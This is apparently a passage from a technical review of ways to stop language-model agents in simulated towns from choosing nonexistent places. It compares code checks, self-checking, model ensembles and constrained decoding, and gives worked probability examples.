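In the consumer town, such a rule could require every target to be on the list of places that the environment gave the resident. It should not count conversations as a source; otherwise, a friend could make an invented café pass the check by inviting the resident there.

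### Letting code make part of the choice

Chu and colleagues also propose combining hand-written logic with the language model, so that code makes some of the decisions and there is less to check afterwards.

*Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents* (Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito, 2025) describes such a hybrid, built for adventure stories in which the player chooses what to do. A developer might require the story to pass through a town and a market before it reaches a cave. The developer writes this rule in a formal language, and a program turns it into an automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. On each turn, GPT-4 reads the last passage and reports where the player is. The automaton uses that location to determine where the story may go next, and GPT-4 writes the new passage.

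The hybrid was compared with GPT-4 working from the same rules in plain English, in 75 games of 20 turns for each of four tasks. The hybrid followed all the rules in 96% to 98.7% of games. With written rules alone, GPT-4 did so in 86.6% and 89.3% of games on the two simpler tasks, but in only 14.7% and 16.0% on the two that also required counting the player's safe choices. Code is much better at counting, so this comparison favors the hybrid. On the task closest to choosing a valid place, the difference was about nine percentage points.

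The hybrid still broke a rule in 9 of its 300 games. The automaton always gave a permitted instruction, but GPT-4 sometimes wrote a passage that didn't follow the instruction. A simulated town could have the same problem if code sent a resident to the Local Diner and the model then described an evening at a bistro. The resident's position and money would be correct, but the invented place could enter their memory through the description.

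City simulators already divide the work between code and the language model in different ways. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* describes one that chooses a destination by combining a place's distance with the agent's memories and preferences. Code is well suited to calculating distance, which a language model can't measure reliably. But researchers studying how people respond to a discount want the model to choose the restaurant, because if code chose it, they would be testing their own formula.

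In the consumer town, code could instead list the places that are open and affordable, and the model could pick one by number. The model would still choose between the diner and the discounted chicken, and the code could reject an answer of 11 from a list of ten. But the code could not detect that the model had written 3 when its reasoning supported 4.

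## Self-checks and ensembles of models

The code checks described above compare an action with data from the environment. A builder could instead ask the model to check its own action, or ask several models and compare their answers. Chu and colleagues proposed an ensemble for this purpose but did not test one.

### Imagining what an action will do

A model can check a proposed action by predicting its result. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in the household text game ALFWorld. A model wrote a short note predicting the result of each of four candidate actions. The same model then rated each candidate from 1 to 9 with that candidate's note in view, and the agent took the action with the highest rating.

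The researchers tested 1,590 decisions from 267 games. They calculated the shortest solution using a planning program with access to the location of every object, so they could grade each choice exactly. At each decision, three of the four candidate actions were admissible. The fourth had been possible elsewhere in the same game but was impossible at that point, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. The experiment therefore tests unmet preconditions, not invented names.

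Chen and Chen changed only the content of the notes to isolate what the notes contributed. Some notes gave the true outcome, taken from the environment. Shuffled notes described the outcome of a different candidate, and flipped notes reported successes as failures and vice versa. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model chose a best action.

| Note on each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
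| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Filler text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Imagined outcome | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Imagined outcome, shuffled | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True outcome, shuffled | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| True outcome, flipped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

True outcomes raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 points. Imagined outcomes changed it by -1.2 to +0.1 points, about the same as filler text. Shuffled and flipped notes made the models' choices much worse, so the models were not simply ignoring the notes.

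Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as having worked. In one game, the agent was at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. The environment responds to going to that same garbage can with "Nothing happens," but the model predicted that the agent would arrive and find the CD. This prediction raised the action's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, which moved it ahead of picking up the CD.

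The notes from Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B described only 25% and 27% of the impossible actions as successful, but they didn't improve the models' choices either. Even without notes, the models chose an impossible action in fewer than 4% of decisions. The notes flagged the failure more than 80% of the time when the models already rated the impossible action lowest, but only 62% of the time in the other decisions, where a warning would have been more useful.

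### Why the notes helped over whole games

Imagined outcomes raised Qwen-27B's success rate over 134 whole games from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as high as with true outcomes (88.8%). But the predictions were mostly wrong. When the agent followed a note that placed the target object somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time.

Chen and Chen's explanation is that, when the model has to choose an action, the notes repeat what it already knows. Late in a game, an action such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't show that the agent has already searched that shelf, so the model has to find this in a long history. A note about the shelf repeats what the agent saw there, while a note about a new place reflects the model's beliefs about where people keep things. Those beliefs are better than nothing. Without notes, a first visit to a place revealed the object only 16% of the time.

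In one game, the agent had to find a watch and put it in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched all twelve shelves again and failed. With notes, it looked in more likely places, found the watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

Results with two other kinds of notes support this explanation. Notes that repeated what the agent had last seen at each destination, with no predictions, raised Qwen's success to 87.3%. Notes that attached imagined outcomes to the wrong candidates lowered it to 76.1%. The single decisions also came early, at a median of step 3, when there was little history to repeat.

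The results for Gemma-31B are less impressive. Imagined outcomes raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it reached 77.6% when it took its first choice without rating candidates. The notes offset most of the harm done by the rating step but brought no net gain. In a simulated town, code could write the more useful kind of note from the town's log, for example that a resident found a shop closed yesterday, without asking a model to imagine anything.

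### Asking whether the action is possible

Chen and Chen also had the models state in one sentence whether an action's preconditions held before predicting its outcome. This reduced the share of impossible actions described as successful to 32% for Llama-8B, 11% for Qwen-27B and 3% for Gemma-31B. But the accuracy of their choices changed by only -0.4, +1.3 and -0.2 points compared with using no notes. Llama-8B also became too pessimistic, predicting failure for a quarter of the actions that were possible. Over whole games, Qwen-27B did about as well with the precondition check (89.6%) as without it (90.3%).

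Notes from a stronger model worked better. When Llama-8B was given notes written by Qwen-27B, its accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and the share of decisions in which it chose an impossible action fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. Qwen's notes didn't help Gemma-31B, which was already as good at recognizing impossible actions, and Llama's notes made both larger models worse. A checker seems to help only when it provides information that the model choosing the action lacks. But a builder who can use the stronger model as a checker might do better to have it choose the actions, since Qwen-27B alone chose a best action 85.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Llama-8B with Qwen's notes.

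Earlier studies had found that models were poor judges of their own plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, reported that GPT-4 approved many invalid plans and that checking its own work appeared to make its plans worse. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a simpler method worked well, in which the model makes many guesses and a reliable external program picks a correct one.

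A recent model can check itself much more effectively if it can look things up. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B listed specific ways an action could be wrong before carrying it out. It then investigated each one, using read-only actions where necessary, and withheld the action if it confirmed any of them. For instance, an agent asked to split a dinner bill might confirm the guest list but miss a message in which one guest canceled. It is more likely to find that message if it looks for reasons the split could be wrong.

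On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, this procedure raised the success rate from 58.4% to 84.7%. When the model didn't reason at length before answering, the rate rose from 48.0% to 81.5%. A resident's model could use the same procedure to check a shop's menu before ordering a smoothie. But code can look up the menu every time, whether or not the model suspects a problem.

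### Voting over samples from one model

The simplest ensemble draws several answers from one model and takes the most common one. If a model names the invented bistro in 10% of its answers and the Local Diner in the rest, a vote among three independent answers picks the bistro only 2.8% of the time. But if the model names the bistro 60% of the time, a vote of three picks it 65% of the time and a vote of eleven picks it 75% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that, with enough samples, a vote almost never picks the right answer if the model is more likely to give a particular wrong one.

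Language models often repeat the same error when asked a question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong. Errors that varied between answers became much rarer in larger models, but errors that appeared in every answer did not. A standard method that looks for disagreement among the answers detected these repeated errors about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse.

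Tests of voting on agents' actions have given mixed results. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had a web agent propose several next actions at every step and take the one it proposed most often. On one benchmark, ten proposals per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2% but used almost ten times as many tokens. On another, with longer tasks on real websites, twenty proposals per step lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%.

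Lee and colleagues suspect that similar actions with different wording split the vote, even though they used a language model to group equivalent answers. A simulated town could have the same problem, since "Local Café" and "The Coffee Shop" may be the same place. When one more call to the model chose among five proposals, success on the second benchmark was 27.4%, compared with 20.2% for a vote. But this extra call sometimes rejected a correct choice on which almost all the proposals agreed.

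Voting on the final answer adds little when an agent's errors come from an early mistake. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 200 questions that required searching for documents. A vote among three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. When all three runs agreed, three of the models were right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run, but the runs agreed on only 54% to 62% of the questions. A simulation could use a fallback when runs disagree, but using it for four meals in ten would have a large effect on the data.

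Two tests in the household game ALFWorld found little or no benefit from voting. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of MetaAct, a voting baseline and a single run both scored 0.851. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) had a small and a large model choose actions together by majority vote. The pair solved 44.8% of 134 tasks, three more tasks than the large model alone (42.5%).

Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Structured Self-Consistency*, reported larger gains from voting over five household plans in VirtualHome. The share of plans that ran to completion rose from 17.7% to 34.1% for one small model and from 37.4% to 42.3% for another. However, before the vote, a program discarded any plan with an action missing from the simulator's library. This check, rather than the vote, would catch an invented name, but Xu and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two.

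Voting can work extremely well when each step has one correct answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, completing more than a million steps without a mistake, with a vote on every move. The model usually finds the correct move in that puzzle, so its errors are mostly occasional slips. Voting is less suited to a resident's choice of dinner, which has several good answers, and it would also make the residents' behavior less varied.

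### When different models make the same mistake

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models check each name, and each misses 10% of the invented ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same name 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. At least two of the three miss it

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. The first figure applies if one objection is enough to reject a name, and the second if it takes a majority. Rejecting on one objection also blocks more real places. If each checker wrongly rejects 2% of real names, at least one of the three rejects almost 6% of them, or about 45 of the consumer town's 770 weekly choices. A majority wrongly rejects about one.

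The errors may also have a shared cause. If a resident remembers a friend's invitation to an invented café, all three checkers may read that memory and accept the café. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a formula for this situation:

β(m) = π + (1 − π) α₀^m

Here β(m) is the chance that all m models are wrong, π is the share of cases in which a shared cause makes them all fail, and α₀ is each model's error rate in the remaining cases. If π is 5% and each checker misses 10% of invented names overall, α₀ is about 5.3%. With three checkers, all three miss 5.01% of the names, and a majority misses 5.8%. Adding more similar checkers cannot bring the miss rate below 5% under any voting rule.

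This example is realistic. It implies a correlation of 0.47 between any two checkers' errors, and Josef Chen measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 current models on two sets of questions. In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. Question format also mattered. For each of 79 science questions, at least one model picked the right option from a list, but all the models failed 10 of the questions when they had to write the answer.

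Other measurements agree that models often fail together:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 5.1% of the items. Independent judges would have done so on fewer than one item in 1,000.
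- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 give 2.18 effective votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. People also disagreed on some of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

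Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36 and pairs from different families 0.26. For two checkers that each miss 10% of invented names, that difference would lower the share both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing one of them with a model that misses only 5% would lower it to 2.9%, even at the higher correlation. In the actual tests, switching families made almost no difference to how often both models accepted a false claim.

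Most of these studies used questions with a few fixed answers, which makes it easier for two models to give the same answer. Models invent the same name less often. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 2,282 names of nonexistent software packages that five recent models had put into their code. All five models had invented 104 of these names. On average, two models shared 22% of the names that either had invented. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in the programming language Rust, models shared 55% of invented module names but 25% of other invented names.

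This is the best evidence for a mixed ensemble, because a second model would often not invent the same place. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that when one model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But a verifier reads a name that another model has already written. It may accept a plausible bistro that it would never have invented itself, and none of these figures measures how often that happens.

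A verifier also needs a rule for when to block an action. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a second model that is asked whether an agent should take an action now and answers "yes" or "no". The system blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, which the builder sets using test cases. In a simulated town, a lower threshold would block more actions involving invented places, but it would also block more valid actions, such as residents' meals.

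### Where no list exists

When the list of places is closed, a lookup catches every name that isn't on the map, so an ensemble adds nothing. Three model checkers would need 2,310 extra calls for a week of 770 choices, and in the example with a shared cause, a majority vote would still miss 5.8% of the invented names.

A lookup can still make mistakes if its list is incomplete. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker that screens computer commands before an agent runs them. Its checks of grammar and of whether the named program exists caught half of all the errors and never rejected a valid command. A third check compared each command's options with the program's help text, which was sometimes incomplete. With this check added, the checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10% of valid ones. A hand-written list of aliases may also be incomplete, although a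 town's map is complete by definition.

Models are more useful for questions that can't be settled by checking a list. A second model could compare the description of a resident's evening with the resident's actual location to catch a bistro that appears only in the description. Models could also judge whether "Local Café" means The Coffee Shop, or whether a cup of coffee is enough for breakfast. Models may agree on a wrong answer to these questions, so a builder should compare some of their answers with human ones.

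Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no human labels. The builder asks each model separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "the description is set at the resident's location" and "the description is set somewhere else". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. The fraction of such cases is a minimum for how often the two models are wrong together. The true rate can be much higher, because the test cannot distinguish two models that accept only the false statement from two models that are right.

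## Decoding restricted to names that exist

Entity checks and second models examine a finished name, whereas constrained decoding keeps the model from writing an invalid one.

### Following a tree of names

The code first arranges the valid names in a prefix tree, where names that begin the same way share a branch. In the consumer town, one branch starts with the token "The" and continues with "Coffee" and "Shop". Another starts with "Local" and continues with "Diner". Every name ends with the quotation mark that closes the "target" field.

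When the model reaches that field, the code repeats four steps for each token:

1. It finds the current position in the tree and collects the tokens that continue a branch.
2. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a probability of zero. This step is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
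4. It samples a token and moves along that branch, stopping after the closing quotation mark.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write these steps as

P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) · 1[s_t ∈ V_C] / Z_t

where P is the model's own probability for token s_t, given the prompt and the text so far. V_C is the set of allowed tokens, the bracket equals 1 for a token in that set and 0 otherwise, and Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives "Local" 0.5, "The" 0.3 and "new" 0.2. No valid name starts with "new", so Z_t is 0.8, and the new probabilities are 0.625 for "Local" and 0.375 for "The". The "new bistro near Oak View Condos" now has a probability of exactly zero, which no written rule can achieve.

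A model can often produce the same name from different tokens, for example "Local" as one token or as "Loc" and "al". *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the probability of an agent's action as a sum over all the token sequences that produce it. If the tree contains only one of these sequences, it may force the model to use one to which it assigns a low probability. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that constraints that don't line up with a model's tokens can significantly reduce accuracy. Code can avoid the problem by accepting any token whose characters continue a valid name.

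### Lists of allowed values in a hosted model's interface

A builder who uses a model over the internet usually can't change its token probabilities directly. Some providers offer the same control through a schema, a description of the required output that the builder sends with the prompt. The schema can give the "target" field an "enum", a list of allowed values. For the consumer town, the enum would hold the ten names on the map.

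OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, says that responses will always follow the supplied schema and will not contain invalid enum values. OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, so it would not prevent a model from naming the invented bistro.

OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in August 2024 and reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that GPT-4o's output matched the schema 100% of the time in its own tests. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, Willison pointed out that tools for open models already guaranteed this by allowing only tokens that fit the schema, and he presumed that OpenAI was doing the same.

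The guarantee does not hold if the model refuses a request for safety reasons. The refusal then replaces the structured answer, and the interface marks it so that code can detect it. A plan for dinner is unlikely to trigger a refusal, but a simulation of crime or drug use might, so the program still needs a fallback.

Builders who run an open model themselves can use free tools such as XGrammar and Outlines. XGrammar works with SGLang and vLLM, two programs for serving language models, and Outlines works with SGLang (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Parser Already Knows*). The consumer town's model, DeepSeek-V3, has public weights, so its builders could use these tools if they had the hardware.

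### How masking changes the choice

Masking can also change how often the model picks each valid name. Suppose the model starts the name of a dinner place with "The" 60% of the time and "Local" 40%. After "The", it continues with "Coffee Shop" 10% of the time and with an invented bistro 90%. After "Local", it always writes "Diner".

| Answer | Model's own probability | Discard invalid answers and resample | Mask each token |
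| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Coffee Shop | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| Local Diner | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| "The" and an invented bistro | 54% | 0% | 0% |

Discarding the bistro and sampling again keeps the ratio between the two real places, so the coffee shop's share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. Masking does not affect the first token, because both "The" and "Local" begin a valid name. If the model writes "The", the mask removes the bistro and leaves "Coffee Shop" as the only continuation, so the coffee shop receives all the probability that belonged to the bistro.

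Greedy decoding makes the difference larger. With masking, it picks "The" and then has to continue with "Coffee Shop", so every resident in this situation goes there, although the model assigns the diner almost seven times as much probability.

Özgü and colleagues adapt a simpler example from earlier work. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the rules allow only 00000 or a string that starts with 1. The 17 valid strings are equally likely, so each should have probability 1/17. With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then write four more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

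This distortion is smaller when the model is less likely to generate a name that doesn't exist. If a good prompt reduced the bistro's probability after "The" from 90% to 1%, resampling would choose the coffee shop 59.8% of the time and masking would choose it 60% of the time. Listing the places in the prompt is therefore still useful when the code also enforces the list.

It isn't obvious that 13% is right for a simulated town. Resampling preserves the model's relative preference for the coffee shop and the diner, but in more than half the cases the resident wanted neither. A person who finds out that a bistro doesn't exist might well choose differently from someone who never thought of it. Still, the 60% arises because the names of the coffee shop and the bistro happen to start with the same word, so renaming the shop "Coffee Shop" could change its sales.

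### Ways to correct the distortion

To remove the distortion, the code has to look ahead. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), it must multiply each token's probability by the probability that the model will go on to complete a valid string after that token. In the example, the second probability is 0.1 after "The" and 1 after "Local", so the weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. This gives the coffee shop 13%, the same as resampling.

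Calculating this probability is intractable for a programming language, because a program can continue in too many ways. A town with ten locations is much easier. The code can have the model score each complete name, divide each score by the total and draw one name from the result:

P(name) / (sum of P over all ten names)

Fujikawa and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for environments whose possible actions can be listed. The model processes the long prompt only once, then the ten short names. But the builder needs the model's probability for a given piece of text, which some hosted models' interfaces don't provide.

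Resampling works with any model, and the check-and-retry policy for invalid names is already a form of it, as long as the retry uses the same prompt. A retry that includes an error message may fix more names, but it no longer preserves the original preferences. In the example, a resident would need just over two attempts on average. If the model invented a name only 1% of the time, resampling would require negligible extra computation.

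Resampling takes a lot of computation when most answers are invalid or the output is long. Some methods reduce this by recording dead ends and steering later samples away from them. Özgü and colleagues tested one of these methods, ASAp, on 14 small formal grammars with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model. ASAp took an average of 16.6 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for ordinary masking. It came closer to the correct probabilities than masking did on only three of the grammars, though the researchers had to limit it to 100 samples per grammar because it required so much computation.

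Their own method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. They collected 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar and recorded which were valid. They then used these answers to train a small statistical model to predict how likely each next token was to lead to a valid answer. A simple version of SHIM improved on masking for 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per answer, slightly less than masking, probably because it avoided some choices that force a long ending. The benefit was less consistent in four tests on database queries, and masking remained the most accurate in one of them.

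*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model to fit the constraint. Its reward requires no example answers and combines how likely the output is given the input with how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training improved greedy decoding under constraints by an average of 9.8 points. On two of the tasks, it matched or exceeded beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and compares them. Beam search would solve the greedy version of the dinner example because it would keep "Local" long enough to compare "Local Diner" with the less probable "The Coffee Shop".

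For a small town, scoring all the names or resampling is simpler than any of these methods, which become more useful when a field can hold thousands of values or has a complex structure.

### Whether masking makes answers worse

Developers often worry that strict output formats make a model less intelligent. In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues argue that most of the damage comes from the instructions in the prompt and very little from the masking.

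They divide constraints into three types. A format constraint fixes the structure of the output, such as JSON with an "answer" field. A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right, for instance by requiring a whole number between 0 and 999. A list of place names is a constraint of this type. A reasoning constraint controls how the model works toward its answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

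Their proof applies when the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same, and when the constraint allows the correct answer Y*. With masking, the probability of that answer becomes

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is again the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, this time measured along the path to Y*. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability. Expected accuracy, which here is just the probability of the correct answer, either stays the same or rises. It rises whenever the mask removes a token that could have led the model off the correct path.

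The dinner example is consistent with the theorem, because masking raises accuracy from 6% to 60% if the coffee shop is the correct answer and leaves it at 40% if the diner is. But if the diner is correct, discarding invalid answers and resampling would raise accuracy to 87%. The theorem compares masking only with accepting the model's first answer and counting it as wrong if it is invalid, so it doesn't show that masking is better than resampling.

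Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten solved the tasks, and the eleventh extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The tasks were school and competition mathematics and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four or eight names. For the four-name puzzle, the validity constraint required exactly four letters.

The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama3-8B. It solved 53.6% of the four-name puzzles both with no constraint and with only a format constraint, and 71.0% when the code also enforced the length. In one puzzle, a model correctly found the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". With a limit of four letters, it wrote "aady". The gain was only 1.0 point for Qwen3.5-27B, which already solved 94.7% of the puzzles with the format constraint.

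Earlier studies had reported that strict formats harm reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tam and colleagues, who found that models did worse when reasoning inside a JSON structure than when reasoning freely. Nguyen and colleagues see the same gap in their own results, but note that this comparison changes the prompt and output format as well as the decoding. The table separates the effect of decoding from that of the prompt and format for the four-name puzzle. Its constrained columns use both format and validity constraints.

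| Model | Reasoning in JSON, unconstrained | Reasoning in JSON, constrained | Free reasoning then JSON, unconstrained | Free reasoning then JSON, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

When the format was the same, the constraint helped all of these models. Moving the reasoning into JSON greatly hurt Llama3-8B, with or without a constraint. Some of the lowest scores reflect strict grading, which counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in a code block, a problem that can be fixed without constrained decoding.

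Constraining the model's reasoning by making it begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%. A builder who wants to restrict place names should therefore let the model think about the evening in ordinary text first, then apply the mask only to the "target" field.

The prompt and the mask should also use the same names. In a small side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues prompted models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed them to output only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%, and three other models lost 6 to 9 points. A simulated town could have a similar problem if its prompt mentions the "Local Café" but its schema accepts only "The Coffee Shop".

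These experiments cover mathematics and letter puzzles, not simulated towns. A puzzle has one correct answer, and a rule about the answer's length gives the model useful information. A simulated resident has several reasonable choices for dinner, and a study of consumer behavior depends on how often residents make each choice. The theorem doesn't address those frequencies.

### A closer test: calls to web services

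Like a simulated town, a web service has a complete list of what exists in it, which is given in a published specification. Programs use the service by calling endpoints. Each endpoint is an address combined with a type of request, and it accepts certain arguments. A model writing a call can invent an endpoint or an argument, just as it can invent a restaurant in a simulated town.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, automatically converted these specifications into constraints and tested the constraints with open models on 395 synthetic tasks for services such as Slack and Google Calendar. In one version, the model wrote the whole call, and in the other, it received the correct endpoint and added only the arguments.

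| Average over open models | Whole call, unconstrained | Whole call, constrained | Arguments only, unconstrained | Arguments only, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented endpoints or arguments | 31% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Correct calls | 13% | 28% | 26% | 57% |

The constraints eliminated inventions for every model, as they must if the code has no bugs, and also made every model more accurate on this set of tasks. On 28 tasks from real software projects, however, 6 of 23 models wrote fewer fully correct calls with the constraints than without them.

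Even with no inventions, 72% of the constrained whole calls in the synthetic tasks were wrong. The models had chosen the wrong endpoint, for example, or left something out. The share of calls that ran at all also fell, from 92% to 81% for whole calls and from 98% to 85% for arguments. Maninger and colleagues suggest that distorted token probabilities may be the reason. (The averages leave out models that wrote no code that could run, so the constrained and unconstrained groups aren't identical.)

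Adding relevant parts of the specification to the prompt, the closest equivalent to listing a town's locations, reduced invented endpoints by 82% in the synthetic tasks but by only 10% in the tasks from real projects. It also made models more likely to add valid arguments that the task didn't need. Combining the specification text with the decoding constraints produced the highest scores, though some models did worse with the combination than with no help.

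Masking slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. Maninger and colleagues wrote their own constraint program and did not optimize it, and they note that other tools add almost no delay. A list of ten places would also be far easier to enforce than a specification with hundreds of endpoints.

### Names, numbers and dedicated outputs

Choosing an option by number can avoid both invented names and distortion. If each number is a single token, the model makes the whole choice in one step, and masking gives the same result as resampling. However, the model also has to match the number to the intended place.

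*MemCtrl* (Dorbala and Manocha, 2026) tested small models in a household simulator that gave every action a number. The simulator's code read the number from the model's plan, but the models were bad at matching numbers to actions. One model planned to "pick up the hammer", a valid action, but gave it the number 51 instead of 28. When the researchers changed the code to read the action's name instead, the agents took significantly more valid actions.

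Dorbala and Manocha don't report the size of this improvement. They used models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably confuse numbers less often, particularly with ten options. They suggest several possible causes, including models' general difficulty with multiple-choice questions and the position of the list at the start of a long prompt. For a simulated town, restricting the field to names and correcting the distortion looks safer than switching to numbers. A builder who prefers numbers can ask for the name too and compare them.

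A more radical design gives each action its own output in the model. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the model's final layer so that it scores actions, such as pressing a calculator button or swapping two items, as well as tokens. The model writes ordinary text until it selects a special action that opens an environment, such as the calculator. The softmax then covers only the actions available in that environment until the environment returns control to text.

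In a simulated town, such a model could reason in text, then switch to a "travel" environment and choose among ten outputs, one for each location. Because it wouldn't spell out names, it couldn't misspell or invent one, and two places whose names start with "The" wouldn't share a first token.

Yue and colleagues set the initial weights of the new outputs so that the model is about as likely to choose an action as to write its description. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards, to teach it when to use each action. The method worked well for arithmetic and for sorting short lists. Preventing a few invented restaurants this way would be a lot of work for a town builder, who would need access to the model's weights, a training run and some way to reward a good choice of dinner.

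### What a valid name doesn't fix

The list of names behind a mask must be kept up to date. Residents can't go to a new shop until it is added to the list, even if they often hear about it, and the mask will still let them choose a closed restaurant that hasn't been removed.

A list of allowed names can make a model perform worse if it leaves out valid options, as happened with a similar constraint in code generation. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a constraint meant to allow only valid programs in TypeScript, a programming language, but it didn't support some legitimate features, such as calling a function that the program defines later. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. When the constraint blocked a normal continuation, models produced unlikely continuations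 instead and sometimes kept writing until they ran out of time.

In further experiments on syntax constraints, Biagiola and colleagues varied how many valid programs the constraint allowed. A complete constraint improved correctness by 2.5% for a large model and 54% for a small one, while incomplete constraints reduced it by up to 97%. A shop missing from the list of allowed names wouldn't make a model write endlessly, because every path in a tree of names is short. The resident would go somewhere else, and the log wouldn't show that the list was the reason.

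Masking does not cover free text, so the description of a dinner at the Local Diner can still mention the bistro and carry it into the resident's memory. Masking the description too would defeat the purpose of free text, since nobody can list every sentence a resident might write. The program could instead build the stored memory from the validated field, for example "ate at Local Diner with Sophie".

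A plan that uses only existing names can also include actions whose preconditions are unmet. Code can prevent some of these failures by rebuilding the list of open and affordable places before each choice. This works less well for a plan that covers a whole day, because the money a resident has at dinner depends on what happens at lunch. Such a plan still needs a guard that runs just before each action.

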